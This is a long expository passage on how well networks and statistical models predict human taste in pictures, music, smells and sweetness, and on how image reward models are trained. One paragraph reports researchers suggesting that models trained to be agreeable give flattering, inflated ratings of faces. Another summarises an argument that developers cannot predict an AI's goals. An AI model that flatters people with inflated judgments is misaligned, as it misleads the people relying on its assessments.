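Prediction accuracy varied widely between kinds of image. In the second set, predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.88 for faces but 0.45 for art. People also agree less about art, so its noise ceiling is lower. One person's ratings of the artworks correlated with the average of everyone else's at 0.28, compared with 0.58 for landscapes.

CLIP's result for art looks much better after a correction for reliability, at 92% of the explainable variance compared with 62% for the best ImageNet network. But the margins of error are wide, from 64% to 120% for CLIP and from 25% to 98% for the other network. No model can explain 120% of the explainable variance, so the range mainly reflects uncertainty about the ceiling. The correction formula is also generous, and it inflates results most when reliability is low. It remains unclear how much of the shared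 taste in art these networks capture.

Conwell and colleagues also fitted a separate read-out for every OASIS rater, each of whom had judged about 224 pictures. Predicted beauty ratings correlated with the rater's own at 0.43 on average, ranging from −0.08 (slightly worse than guessing) for the least predictable person to 0.67 for the most predictable.

People whose ratings differed most from the group's had the least predictable ratings. The correlation between agreement with the group and predictability was 0.68. Everyone had rated about the same number of pictures, so a shortage of data for unusual people can't explain this. Their taste may depend on things the features don't capture, or some of them may have rated carelessly.

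Newer work has used *vision-language models*, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. Ryu and Yanaka, in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026), fitted read-outs to these models' internal activity, using 100 ratings from each person. The predictions correlated with people's other ratings at about 0.61 for photographs and 0.57 for artworks. When they replaced each person's ratings with the average ratings of the same pictures, the correlation barely changed for photographs but fell to about 0.42 for artworks. The read-outs therefore captured mostly shared taste in photographs, while a person's own ratings added a lot for art.

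A hundred ratings is a lot to ask of a new user. Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026), in *Undertone*, reduce the number by first learning how other people's weights vary. The method begins with the crowd's average weights and moves them towards the new person's as ratings arrive. For a single weight, the estimate is

*ŵ* = (*μ*/*τ*² + Σ*xy*/*σ*²) / (1/*τ*² + Σ*x*²/*σ*²)

where *μ* is the crowd's average weight, *τ*² is how much the weight varies between people, *σ*² is the noise in a rating, *x* is a picture's score on the feature and *y* is the person's rating, measured from that person's average.

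Suppose the crowd's average weight for concreteness is 0.4, the variance between people (*τ*²) is 0.25, and the noise variance is 1. Ben prefers abstract pictures, so his true weight is −0.4. If every picture scores either 1 or −1 on concreteness and the noise in Ben's ratings averages out, the estimate of his weight is 0 after four ratings, −0.24 after sixteen and −0.37 after a hundred. If people hardly differed on this feature, *τ*² would be smaller and it would take more ratings to move the estimate.

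On a test with photographs, this method reached a correlation of 0.64 without any ratings from the person, 0.65 with ten and 0.68 with a hundred. For artworks, it reached 0.42, 0.53 and 0.63. The raters who agreed least with the crowd about photographs gained more than most from giving their own ratings, but predictions for them reached only 0.52 even with a hundred ratings. Jadhav and colleagues warn that the method pulls its predictions towards majority taste, so it is least useful to people unlike anyone in the original data.

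### Read-outs on unfamiliar images

Read-outs are usually tested on new pictures from the same collection they were trained on. Conwell and colleagues made the test harder by fitting read-outs to one of two collections and testing them on the other. Read-outs fitted to landscapes in one collection predicted the beauty of landscapes in the other with a correlation of 0.45 to 0.47. This is a clear success, but the correlation is lower than when read-outs were both fitted and tested on OASIS landscapes, where the networks averaged about 0.76 across the three kinds of rating.

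Transfer between different kinds of image was worse. Predictions from a read-out fitted to landscapes in the second set correlated at 0.31 with ratings of OASIS images in general. For a read-out fitted to faces, the correlation was only 0.055, too low to be of much use, even though the same networks had predicted ratings of faces better than those of any other kind of image.

This makes sense if the face read-out gave weight to features that separate attractive faces from unattractive ones, such as smooth skin. In pictures of storms or puppies, those features may be absent or unrelated to beauty. The network's other features could still suit such pictures, but the read-out would have to be fitted again with new ratings.

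Ryu and Yanaka's results support this distinction. They took a network that had learned personal taste from photographs and fine-tuned it on 100 artwork ratings from each person. It reached a correlation of only 0.21, while new read-outs from a general vision-language model reached 0.57 with the same number of ratings. General features therefore seem to carry over to new kinds of image better than a model already specialised for one kind. A system that generates pictures unlike those in its training data would still be unable to check whether its current weights apply to them.

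### What successful prediction shows about the brain

If a weighted sum of a network's features predicts beauty, those features must contain the necessary information in an easily accessible form. Conwell and colleagues also suggest that perception may contribute more to feelings about images than many psychological theories allow. They argue that visual processing could be sufficient for much of what people feel, because their networks perform no other kind of processing.

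But the value comes from the human ratings used to set the read-out's weights, not from the network. Suppose people love beaches because of happy holidays. A read-out could predict high ratings for beaches from a network that can distinguish sand from rubbish, even though nothing in the network corresponds to the holidays. The researchers describe such features as statistical proxies. The read-out resembles Byrnes's thought assessors, which also learn to predict value from general-purpose signals, but this resemblance is not evidence that the brain contains thought assessors.

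The introduction to *Language modulates vision* (2025) describes a finding that models trained only on text predict activity in visual areas of human and macaque brains about as well as vision models do. This is another reason for caution, because a macaque's visual cortex does not process sentences. Two systems can therefore organise information in similar ways while working very differently.

*Dynamic neural representations of scene beauty are relatively unaffected by stimulus timing* measured people's brain activity as they viewed natural scenes for a tenth of a second each. Their brain activity began to vary with a scene's beauty 100 to 150 milliseconds after it appeared, and did so most strongly after 250 to 300 milliseconds. Their beauty ratings correlated at 0.93 with ratings from an earlier experiment that showed the scenes for 1.45 seconds. The early start fits the idea that judgments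 of beauty depend largely on rapid visual processing. By the later peak, however, other brain regions could have sent signals back to visual areas.

### Bodily sensations

People's reactions to beauty also involve their bodies, which the networks lack. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) compared people with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on this point. They used data from 511 people in Japan, who had each looked at about 18 of 347 photographs. The participants rated each photograph's beauty, chose the three emotions they felt most strongly and clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt something. The researchers asked the models similar questions.

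Again, the models' average beauty ratings were closer to the human average than a typical person's ratings were, but they were about 1.4 points too high on a nine-point scale. Most emotions were related to beauty in similar ways in people and models. Joy and satisfaction went with high ratings, and disgust and anxiety with low ones. Awe was also strongly linked with beauty in the models' ratings, as it often is in writing on aesthetics, but not in people's ratings.

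People and the models gave very different answers about the body. In people, beauty was significantly associated only with sensations in the upper abdomen. Most of the models' answers did not show this link. Instead, their reports of sensations in the hands and feet decreased as beauty increased. The models also associated arousal with many parts of the body, whereas people associated it only with the lower abdomen.

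Abe and colleagues suggest that *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal state, is hard to learn from text because people find these sensations difficult to describe. Developers may also have taught the models to avoid such descriptions. One of Anthropic's published principles for training Claude is to prefer responses that do not imply having a body. The tasks also differed, because people clicked where they felt something, while the models assigned numbers to seven body parts that they associated with the picture. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers do not know whether newer ones would answer the same way.

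These findings are compatible with the success of the read-outs. If a beautiful view causes both a high rating and a feeling in the abdomen, a network can predict the rating from the view without modelling the feeling. The body could also influence the rating, for instance when someone is tired or hungry, but such influences vary from person to person and would mostly cancel out in an average over a hundred raters. The high scores for average ratings are therefore weak evidence of how much the body contributes to one person's judgment on one day.

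### Asking multimodal models to judge

Researchers can skip the read-out and ask a modern vision-language model how beautiful a picture is. This works well for photographs. Jadhav and colleagues asked six fairly small open models to rate 3,000 photographs from 1 to 10. For each model, they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, and then combined the six results. Although they did not train the models on ratings for this purpose, the combined scores correlated at 0.835 with the average human ratings. A widely used *aesthetic predictor*, a model trained on ratings to score how good an image looks, reached 0.62 on the same photographs. The original training data of at least one of the six models may have included the photographs, but removing that model slightly improved the result.

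For art, models' answers predict people's ratings much less accurately than the models' features do. When Ryu and Yanaka asked models to rate artworks, the scores correlated with individual people's ratings at only 0.10 to 0.23, compared with 0.57 for read-outs from the same models. Part of this gap arises because the read-outs had learned from each person's ratings and the direct answers had not. But read-outs trained on average ratings still reached about 0.42, so a model can contain information about taste that it does not use when it answers.

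Models may score things wrongly even when they rank them as people do. Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026), in *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, asked four commercial models to rate 102 faces that 2,513 people had already rated. Claude, Gemini and GPT ranked the faces much as the human average did, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.76. Grok's correlation was 0.58, about the same as a typical person's. But on a seven-point scale where people gave an average of 3.0, the models' averages ranged from 4.4 to 5.2. The researchers, who work for a company that sells beauty advice, suggest that training models to be agreeable may have made them flattering. A model could therefore help someone pick the more attractive of two portraits, but its scores will probably be too high.

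The models in that study are no longer the most capable. *PixelBench* (2026) used the more recent GPT-6 Astra to judge pixel art, small pictures built from visible squares of colour. For each task, the model scored twelve artworks one at a time, and the researchers compared its ranking with the human consensus. When the model was given a reference image, its ranking agreed with the consensus at a Kendall's *τ* of 0.557. If we ignore ties, this means it put about 78% of pairs in the same order as people did, compared with 50% by chance.

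Recognising that something looks bad is easier than explaining why. *AUV-Bench* (2026) tested how well several recent models judge the appearance of app and website interfaces. The models' ratings agreed moderately with those of professional designers, and the models could often tell which of two versions someone had deliberately made worse. But the best model gave a completely correct diagnosis, including which design principle the change violated and where, in only 24.7% of cases.

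Beauty can also depend on where a picture will appear. A cheerful beach photograph may be lovely but wrong for a funeral notice. *AesCanvas* (2026) reports that, on a test of whether images suit their context, the best general models were right up to 91.7% of the time, while every model specialised in aesthetics scored below 30%. In yes-or-no cases, the specialised models accepted 59% to 77% of the images, although only 38% were suitable. They may have learned to recognise attractive pictures without considering what the pictures are for.

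Models that judge written criticism have their own biases. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), four models chose between a person's critique of a photograph and one written by an AI. When the researchers shortened the AI's critiques from 50–150 words to 30–60, all four models chose them less often. The drop was 18.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 12.4 for GPT-5.5, 7.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 6.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four agreed on only half of the pairs before the change and 55% afterwards, so the winner often depended on which model was judging.

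## Pleasure in music, smells and sweet tastes

Networks can predict much of people's shared taste in pictures, but vision may be an unusually easy case because pictures are plentiful and many come with captions. Hearing, smell and taste start from different physical signals, and researchers have collected far fewer judgments about them. Testing networks on these senses can help show whether the success with pictures depends on something peculiar to vision.

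### Surprise and uncertainty in chords

People listening to a song constantly half-guess what comes next. To put numbers on those guesses, Vincent Cheung and his colleagues trained a statistical model on 80,000 chords from 745 American chart hits (Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, *The Science of a Billboard Hit Song*, 2019). The model learns which chords tend to follow which sequences. One part learns from the whole collection, as a stand-in for years of listening, and another learns only from the song so far. Together they give a probability *p* for every chord that could come next.

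The *surprise* of the chord that arrives is

*S* = −log₂ *p*(chord | earlier chords)

and the listener's *uncertainty* just before it arrives is the average surprise to be expected:

*U* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum covers all the possible chords. Suppose that after one sequence the model gives C major a probability of 90%, and F major and A minor 5% each. Uncertainty is low, at 0.57 bits. If C major arrives, its surprise is only 0.15 bits, but F major would have a surprise of 4.32 bits. After another sequence, C major has a probability of 40% and three other chords have 20% each. Uncertainty is now 1.92 bits, and even C major has a surprise of 1.32 bits.

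In the 2019 experiment, 39 people used a slider to rate how pleasant they found each chord in 30 progressions from these songs. The researchers had removed the lyrics and melodies so that nobody would recognise a song and enjoy the memory of it. According to the institute, people enjoyed a surprising chord when they had felt sure what was coming, and an unsurprising chord when they had felt unsure.

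Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure*, reanalysed the same ratings and reported the size of each effect. If every quantity is measured in standard deviations from its average, and everything else is held equal, their estimates give

pleasantness = −0.314*S* − 0.137*U* − 0.104*SU*

The table works this out for chords one standard deviation above or below average.

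| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Low surprise** | +0.35 | +0.28 |
| **High surprise** | −0.07 | −0.56 |

A surprising chord reduces pleasure much less when the listener felt sure what would come next than when the listener was uncertain. But on these estimates, even listeners who felt sure liked the expected chord a little more. Surprise would add to pleasure only if uncertainty were about three standard deviations below average, which must be rare. The interaction between surprise and uncertainty is therefore better supported than the idea that people generally enjoy a surprise.

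*S* is the negative of the sensory reward in Brielmann and Dayan's formula. The negative effect of surprise fits their assumption that people like what they can process easily. The effect also depends on learning. When 25 other people rated how surprising the chords were, the statistical model predicted musicians' ratings better than non-musicians'.

Cheung and colleagues also tested a model with no musical knowledge, which only compares the sound of each chord with a fading memory of the last few seconds. Listeners found chords more pleasant when they differed from this memory, but less pleasant when they were surprising given learned patterns. The two models together predicted ratings better than either alone, so listeners seem to evaluate a chord in at least two ways, only one of which requires long experience of a musical style.

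Another research group had already found the interaction between surprise and uncertainty in melodies, according to *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*. The groups' results differ on whether the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system, responds to the pleasure of musical surprise.

### Consonance among the Tsimane'

Western listeners usually find some combinations of notes pleasant (*consonant*) and others harsh (*dissonant*), even when the notes are played on their own. Thinkers since Pythagoras have looked for the cause in the physics of sound. The Tsimane', who live in the Bolivian Amazon, have had little exposure to Western music, so their judgments help to show how much of this preference comes from physics and how much from habit.

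*Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations* compared the Tsimane', an Amazonian people, with listeners in the United States. The two groups were similar in which pairs of notes they tended to hear as a single sound, but only the Americans found consonant pairs more pleasant than dissonant ones. Their preference was 1.21 standard deviations for synthetic notes and 0.65 for sung ones. Among the Tsimane' the figures were 0.10 and 0.02, too small to distinguish from no preference.

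*Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition* divides consonance into interference and harmonicity. Interference is the rough, fluttering quality of frequencies that are too close together for the ear to separate. Harmonicity is how nearly the combined frequencies match those of a single note. The Tsimane' disliked interference, as Western listeners do, but they did not prefer harmonicity, although they could hear it. Culture also influences how people consciously judge rough intervals, but not their automatic aversion to them (*Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals*), so even the response to roughness may have a learned part on top of a shared one.

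*The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* notes that other researchers have disputed whether the Tsimane' result holds more widely, and adds that variation between cultures does not rule out a shared biological basis. The result does show that people can hear the same property and value it differently. An AI with a perfect model of human hearing would still have to find out from each group of listeners whether they like harmonicity.

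The pleasantness of single chords is easy to predict once listeners have supplied ratings. Frank and Harrison (2026) collected ratings from 106 people online for *Modeling individual differences in chord pleasantness judgments*. In their supplement, *Individual Differences in Chord Pleasantness*, a weighted sum of six features accounts for about 90% of the variation in the average ratings. Roughness has by far the largest weight, followed by how well the chord fits a major scale and how familiar it is. Harmonicity makes no clear difference once the other features are included. No short formula for pictures has done nearly as well, but a single chord is much simpler than a picture, and two of the three most important features, scale fit and familiarity, depend on a musical tradition.

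### Preferences for voices

Average ratings leave out individual taste, which plays a large part in how people rate voices. For *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, 22 trained Brazilian singers recorded three melodies in five styles. They sang each melody as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and spoke its words to an adult and to a baby. In Frankfurt, 62 people rated all 330 recordings, then rated them again within two weeks.

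Private taste made up 59% of stable taste for speech to a baby, 61% for lullabies and opera, 74% for pop and 75% for speech to an adult. People agreed about opera as much as about lullabies, although the researchers had expected the most agreement about lullabies, which exist in many cultures, and the least about opera. Half of the listeners said they liked opera, and they may have learned similar standards for it. The relatively high agreement about speech to a baby seems to have come from a shared dislike, and some participants called it annoying.

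A listener's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.49 on average, so even a model that perfectly captured a typical listener's stable taste could reach a correlation of only about 0.70 with one set. The model would also need information about what the singer was doing. People tended to like the same women across the three singing styles (average ratings correlated at 0.57 to 0.71), but the women's average ratings when speaking to adults were almost unrelated to their ratings when speaking to babies (−0.07).

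Acoustic measurements may not be the best features for this task. In earlier work by the same group, qualities that people heard in pop voices, such as breathiness and pitch accuracy, predicted liking better than standard acoustic measurements did.

### Models trained to score music

Companies and researchers now want automatic scores for whole recordings, mainly to improve systems that generate music. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a reward model in much the same way as the read-outs for pictures. Large networks already trained on audio and text turn each clip and its prompt into 2,048 numbers. The researchers left those networks unchanged and trained only a small network on top, using 17,554 pairs of clips with known human preferences.

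Most of the pairs came from *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025). For that study, 2,500 people made 15,000 comparisons among 6,000 songs generated by 12 systems. That is a large collection for music, but small compared with the millions of captioned pictures available for vision.

On 2,035 new pairs, TuneJury gave the higher score to the clip people had preferred 70.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its accuracy was about 46% when the two scores were nearly equal and about 97% when they were furthest apart. Some of the easy pairs came from a collection in which the researchers had kept only songs with clearly different ratings. The score depends almost entirely on the sound, since a version given only the prompts was right 51.5% of the time.

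Whether 71% is good depends on how often people agree. Two of the researchers judged 30 pairs from Music Arena, a website where visitors vote for one of two generated clips, without seeing the votes. They matched the recorded vote on 19 and 21 pairs, or 63% and 70%, while TuneJury matched 71.9% of 1,340 votes from the same site. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that 30 pairs are too few to establish an upper limit on accuracy. The two researchers agreed with each other on 26 of the 30, so they may have shared a taste that differed from that of many visitors.

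Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) provide a better estimate in *CMI-RewardBench*. They had 31 people judge pairs of clips from 23 music generators, and three annotators later judged 500 of the pairs again. The new judgments of which clip was better as music matched the original ones 75.2% of the time. The models' figures on the same 500 pairs were as follows.

| Judge | Agreement with the original choice |
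|---|---|
| Reward model trained by Ma and colleagues | 78.2% |
| People judging again | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 60.4% |

The specialised model did slightly better than the people, probably because it had learned from other choices by the same pool of annotators and so approximated their average taste. Neither the people nor the general models reached 80%. Ma and colleagues treat the general models' shortfall from 80% as a gap in ability, but the gap between those models and people is 5 to 15 percentage points. Newer general models may have narrowed it.

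These tests mostly miss a weakness that appears with real recordings. In a set with music from four generators and one real source, listeners rated the real music highest for musicality, but TuneJury ranked it third, even though it ordered the four generators exactly as the listeners did. Few of its training pairs included real music, so it had little chance to learn how real recordings compare with generated ones. Ma and colleagues used their own model to pick the best of up to ten generated clips, but people still consistently preferred real recordings.

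Kim and colleagues also adjusted the output of two generators to raise TuneJury's score. TangoFlux's clips had scored poorly at first, and the adjusted clips were also closer to a reference collection of real tracks and matched their prompts better. A small version of Stable Audio Open started with a higher score, which rose further, but both of the other measures got worse. Those measures are also automatic, so they do not show whether listeners would have liked the new clips less.

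### Molecules and the pleasantness of odours

Sounds and colours vary along physical scales such as frequency, and a small change in frequency usually makes a small change in what people perceive, but smell has no such scale. People have around 400 types of odour receptor, and each type responds to many molecules, so the brain receives a combination of responses for every odour. A slight change in a molecule's shape can alter which receptors it activates. The two mirror-image forms of carvone contain the same atoms with the same bonds, yet one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. Molecules with very different structures can also smell alike, as many musks do.

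*The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures* (Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues, 2022) tested whether chemistry can predict liking despite this irregularity. The study included 225 people from nine non-Western cultures, among them hunter-gatherers, farmers and city dwellers. Each person smelled ten single-molecule odours from pen-like dispensers and ranked them from most to least pleasant. Ranking allowed people who do not use numerical scales to take part.

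The identity of the molecule explained 41% of the variation in the rankings, culture 6%, and differences between individuals 54% (figures are rounded). The individual share includes noise as well as personal taste. The 6% for culture may be slightly too high, because culture still appeared to explain 2% when the researchers randomly shuffled people between cultures. Two people from the same culture ranked about 66% of odour pairs in the same order, compared with about 64% for two people from different cultures.

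The choice of odours affects these shares, as it does for faces. The researchers picked ten odours that people in New York had rated from unpleasant to pleasant, so agreement was easier to find than it would be among ten flower scents. The odours were also single molecules, which lack the associations of a familiar dish. *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* found that culture and local environment played a meaningful role and that familiarity reliably predicted pleasantness. People in that study agreed most about familiar, pleasant food smells. *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception of 909 individuals* lists other influences from earlier research, including age, repeated exposure and the label on the bottle.

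Arshamian and colleagues then tested whether a model could predict the rankings from chemistry alone. They trained it on New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other molecules, each described by several thousand chemical properties. The model, a *random forest*, averages the predictions of many decision trees. In every culture, the model's ranking of the ten test odours was closer to the group's average ranking than the ranking of a randomly chosen member was. Models that predict the beauty of pictures also come closer to the average rating than individual raters do.

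A system can also predict how pleasant a smell is without knowing the molecule. *Predicting Odor Pleasantness with an Electronic Nose* used a device whose sensors react to chemicals in the air, and predicted the pleasantness of new odours about as accurately as a new human smeller could. The predictions held for both Israeli and Ethiopian participants.

These results do not settle whether the shared preferences are inborn. Rotting food makes people ill everywhere, so people in all ten places could have learned the same dislikes. This would fit the evidence that people learn most of their responses to smells by association. For training a model, how the preferences arose matters less than the agreement, which allows ratings from one city to be useful elsewhere.

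### Sweetness, sucralose and ice cream

Sweet taste begins much more simply, when sugar binds to a receptor on the tongue made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. The taste cells then send a signal to the brainstem, which passes it on to the taste cortex and the reward system. Cats have no working gene for T1R2 and are indifferent to sugar, although it would give them energy too.

The sweetener sucralose is table sugar with three of its hydroxyl groups (each an oxygen and a hydrogen atom) replaced by chlorine atoms. It activates the same receptor as sugar and is about 600 times as sweet by weight, but the body absorbs little of it and gets almost no energy from it. The perceptual evaluator for sweetness therefore responds to activation of the receptor, even though the receptor presumably evolved because calories were valuable.

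The gut provides a slower check on food than taste does. Charles Zuker's laboratory at Columbia University reported in 2020 that mice given both sugar and an artificial sweetener gradually came to prefer the sugar, even when they could not taste sweetness, because sensors in the intestine detect glucose and signal to the brain. A form of glucose that the body cannot use for energy had the same effect, so these sensors, like taste, respond to a molecule and not to calories.

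Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also works on the risks of advanced AI, draw a broader lesson from such cases in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Evolution favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food. An observer who knew only this might have guessed that people would seek out fat with honey and salt. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted ice cream, which people want frozen, let alone a sweetener without energy. They think developers similarly cannot predict what an AI will want from what they trained it to do.

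One reply is that a system can learn human tastes by observing which foods people buy, finish and recommend, without starting from an account of how those tastes evolved. The odour model likewise used ratings from New York and needed no theory of why people like vanilla.

This reply is good for predicting familiar tastes but weaker for things nobody has tried yet. In a world with only natural foods, sweetness and calories would mostly occur together, so a model could accurately predict what people like by relying on calories. It would then be wrong about sucralose until someone tasted it. The reply also does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares's main conclusion, which is about an AI's own goals. A system could know exactly which ice cream people like without being motivated to provide any.

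### Comparing the senses

The results use different measures, so the last column of this table cannot rank the senses.

| Domain | Input to the model | Human judgments | Accuracy for shared taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | Features from a trained network | 900 pictures with about 100 beauty ratings each | 57% of explainable variance for an average network |
| Single chords | Six acoustic and musical features | Ratings from 106 people | About 90% of the variance in average ratings |
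| Generated music | Features from trained networks | 17,554 pairs of clips | 71% of new pairs, with 50% expected by chance |
| Odours | Chemical properties of a molecule | 466 molecules rated in New York | Closer to a culture's average than a random member |

Sweetness has a simpler input than music or smell, but cookbooks show that how much people enjoy something sweet also depends on how sweet it is, what comes with it and how hungry they are.

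Shared taste is predictable in vision, hearing and smell, so the result for pictures does not depend on the visual system. The senses differ more in how a model gets its features. For pictures and music, networks can learn useful features from huge unrated collections. Recordings of smells hardly exist, so the odour model had to rely on properties that chemists could already compute, and people had to sniff another molecule for each new training example.

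## How reward models of visual taste are built

Developers build reward models of visual taste from people's judgments of pictures, which are much more plentiful than judgments of songs or smells. They collect either ratings of single pictures or choices between two. A large pretrained network converts each picture, and often the prompt used to generate it, into a list of numbers. The developers then fit a formula or a small network that turns this list into a score, and sometimes adjust the large network as well. They can use the score to filter training data, pick the best of several outputs or train a generator.

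### Learning from ratings

Many aesthetic predictors learn from AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis), a collection that computer vision researchers copied in 2012 from the photography contest website dpchallenge.com. It contains 255,530 photographs, with an average of 210 votes each on a scale from 1 to 10 (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026, *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*).

Models usually learn from such votes by regression, which trains them to predict the mean rating, as *VILA* (2023) explains. *AVA* kept the individual votes and found that photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional. A model trained only on the mean ratings cannot learn this pattern.

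Members also judged how good a photograph was for its contest's theme, such as skyscapes, so a 6 in one contest might not mean the same as a 6 in another. Photographs in contests about negative emotions, such as fear, tended to get lower votes. A model trained on the raw averages could therefore learn to give frightening pictures low scores even when they are good.

The best-known aesthetic predictor comes from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, trained the predictor on human ratings from three sources, which Taylor and colleagues traced.

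| Source | Images | Average ratings per image | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210 | Members of a photography website |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

About 60% of the images were photographs from AVA. The second source contains AI-generated pictures, and its fifty most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings. None of the three sources contains choices between pairs of images. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the ratings as how much people like an image on a scale from 1 to 10, but this does not quite fit the contest votes in AVA.

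The predictor is a weighted sum of features from CLIP, the network that learned to match pictures with captions. It has the same form as the read-outs that Conwell and colleagues fitted to beauty ratings, and it does not consider the prompt. Schuhmann also tried more complicated networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better, but he chose the weighted sum because the pictures it ranked highest looked best to him.

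LAION used the predictor to filter a collection of 2.37 billion images with English captions. About 600 million of them, or a quarter, scored 5 or higher, and the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on these images.

### Learning from choices

Ratings are prone to what Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) calls score drift. A person's idea of what deserves a 7 can shift during a session, so early and late ratings don't match. People who choose between two pictures don't need to keep a scale in mind.

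To turn choices into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If picture A has the score *r*ᴬ and picture B has the score *r*ᴮ, the *Bradley–Terry* model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

Suppose a reward model gives a harbour scene 2.5 and a still life 1.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person will choose the harbour is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73, or 73 people in 100. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12.5 and 11.5 would give the same prediction.

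During training, developers adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty of −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability that the model gave to what the person chose. Choosing the harbour adds 0.31, and choosing the still life adds 1.31. If 75 of 100 people choose the harbour, the total penalty is smallest when the gap between their scores is ln(75/25), or about 1.10. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows that the training methods of several well-known reward models are equivalent to this one, although the original papers write them differently.

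Bradley–Terry scores don't distinguish indifference from an even split in taste. The gap between two pictures is zero if everyone is indifferent between them, but also if half of the crowd shares Anna's taste and loves the harbour while the other half shares Ben's and can't stand it.

### From ImageReward to HPSv3

Three reward models from 2023, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, set the pattern. Each scores a picture made for a prompt, and learned to do so from people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt. ImageReward used 137,000 comparisons by annotators. PickScore used the Pick-a-Pic collection, in which visitors to a website typed their own prompts and chose between the results. A later version of Pick-a-Pic has 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026). HPSv2 used 798,000 choices. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten,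 Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) reports that just 57 people made them.

These models used CLIP or a similar network as their base. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues replaced it with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, and adjusted all of its parameters during training. They also collected a dataset, HPDv3, with 1.08 million images and 1.17 million comparisons. It includes pictures from 16 generators and about 58,000 real photographs, which earlier datasets had mostly left out. HPSv3 estimates a range of plausible scores for each picture instead of a single number, so that training can allow for mistaken labels. This raised accuracy on new HPDv3 pairs slightly, from 76.3% to 76.9%.

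Ma and colleagues tested the models on held-out choices from four datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the preferred picture higher.

| Source of the choices | LAION predictor | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward's data | 57.4 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 56.8 | 61.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 72.8 |
| HPSv2's data | 76.8 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 85.4 |
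| HPDv3 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 76.9 |

The LAION predictor, which doesn't use the prompts, did better than ImageReward on HPSv2's data, so many of the choices in that data must have depended on how the images looked. On Pick-a-Pic, the predictor was only a little better than chance, perhaps because visitors who had typed their own prompts cared more about getting what they asked for.

HPSv3 scores highest in every row of the table, but it was trained on pairs from all four sources. It leads the best older model in the table by 11 percentage points on its own dataset and by only one to two points on the others. MPS, which is not in the table, scored slightly higher than HPSv3 on ImageReward's data, at 67.5%.

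The researchers also trained the same network on one older dataset at a time. Trained on Pick-a-Pic, it matched 70.6% of new choices from that dataset but only 61.0% of ImageReward's. Trained on ImageReward, it matched 65.5% of ImageReward's choices and 64.4% of Pick-a-Pic's. Since the network was the same each time, these differences come from the pictures, people and instructions behind each dataset.

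On average, annotators agreed with one another 59.9% of the time in HPSv2's data and 76.5% of the time in HPDv3. A model's accuracy can exceed these rates because a model can match the combined choice of several people more often than a single person does, as happened with average beauty ratings.

Ma and colleagues tested HPSv3 and also used it to select pictures. For each prompt, they had four generators each make several pictures and kept the generator whose pictures had the highest average score. They then repeatedly used its best picture as the starting point for new ones.

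### The question and the people who answer it

A reward model learns to predict how annotators would answer the question they were given. HPSv3's annotators were told to weigh fine detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities, not only how well the picture matched the text. The resulting score mixes beauty with technical quality and faithfulness to the prompt, and nobody can tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

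The annotators also had to pass a test. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs, with about 80% agreement. Candidates then judged 20 of these pairs and had to match the artists' answer on at least 16. This screens out nearly all people who click at random, who would pass less than 1% of the time. But it also selects for taste similar to the artists', since a careful person who agreed with them on 70% of pairs would pass only about 24% of the time.

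Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each new pair, and Ma and colleagues kept a pair for training only if confidence in the result was at least 95%. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that this discards disagreement, where unconventional preferences would appear. They add that almost 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40 years old.

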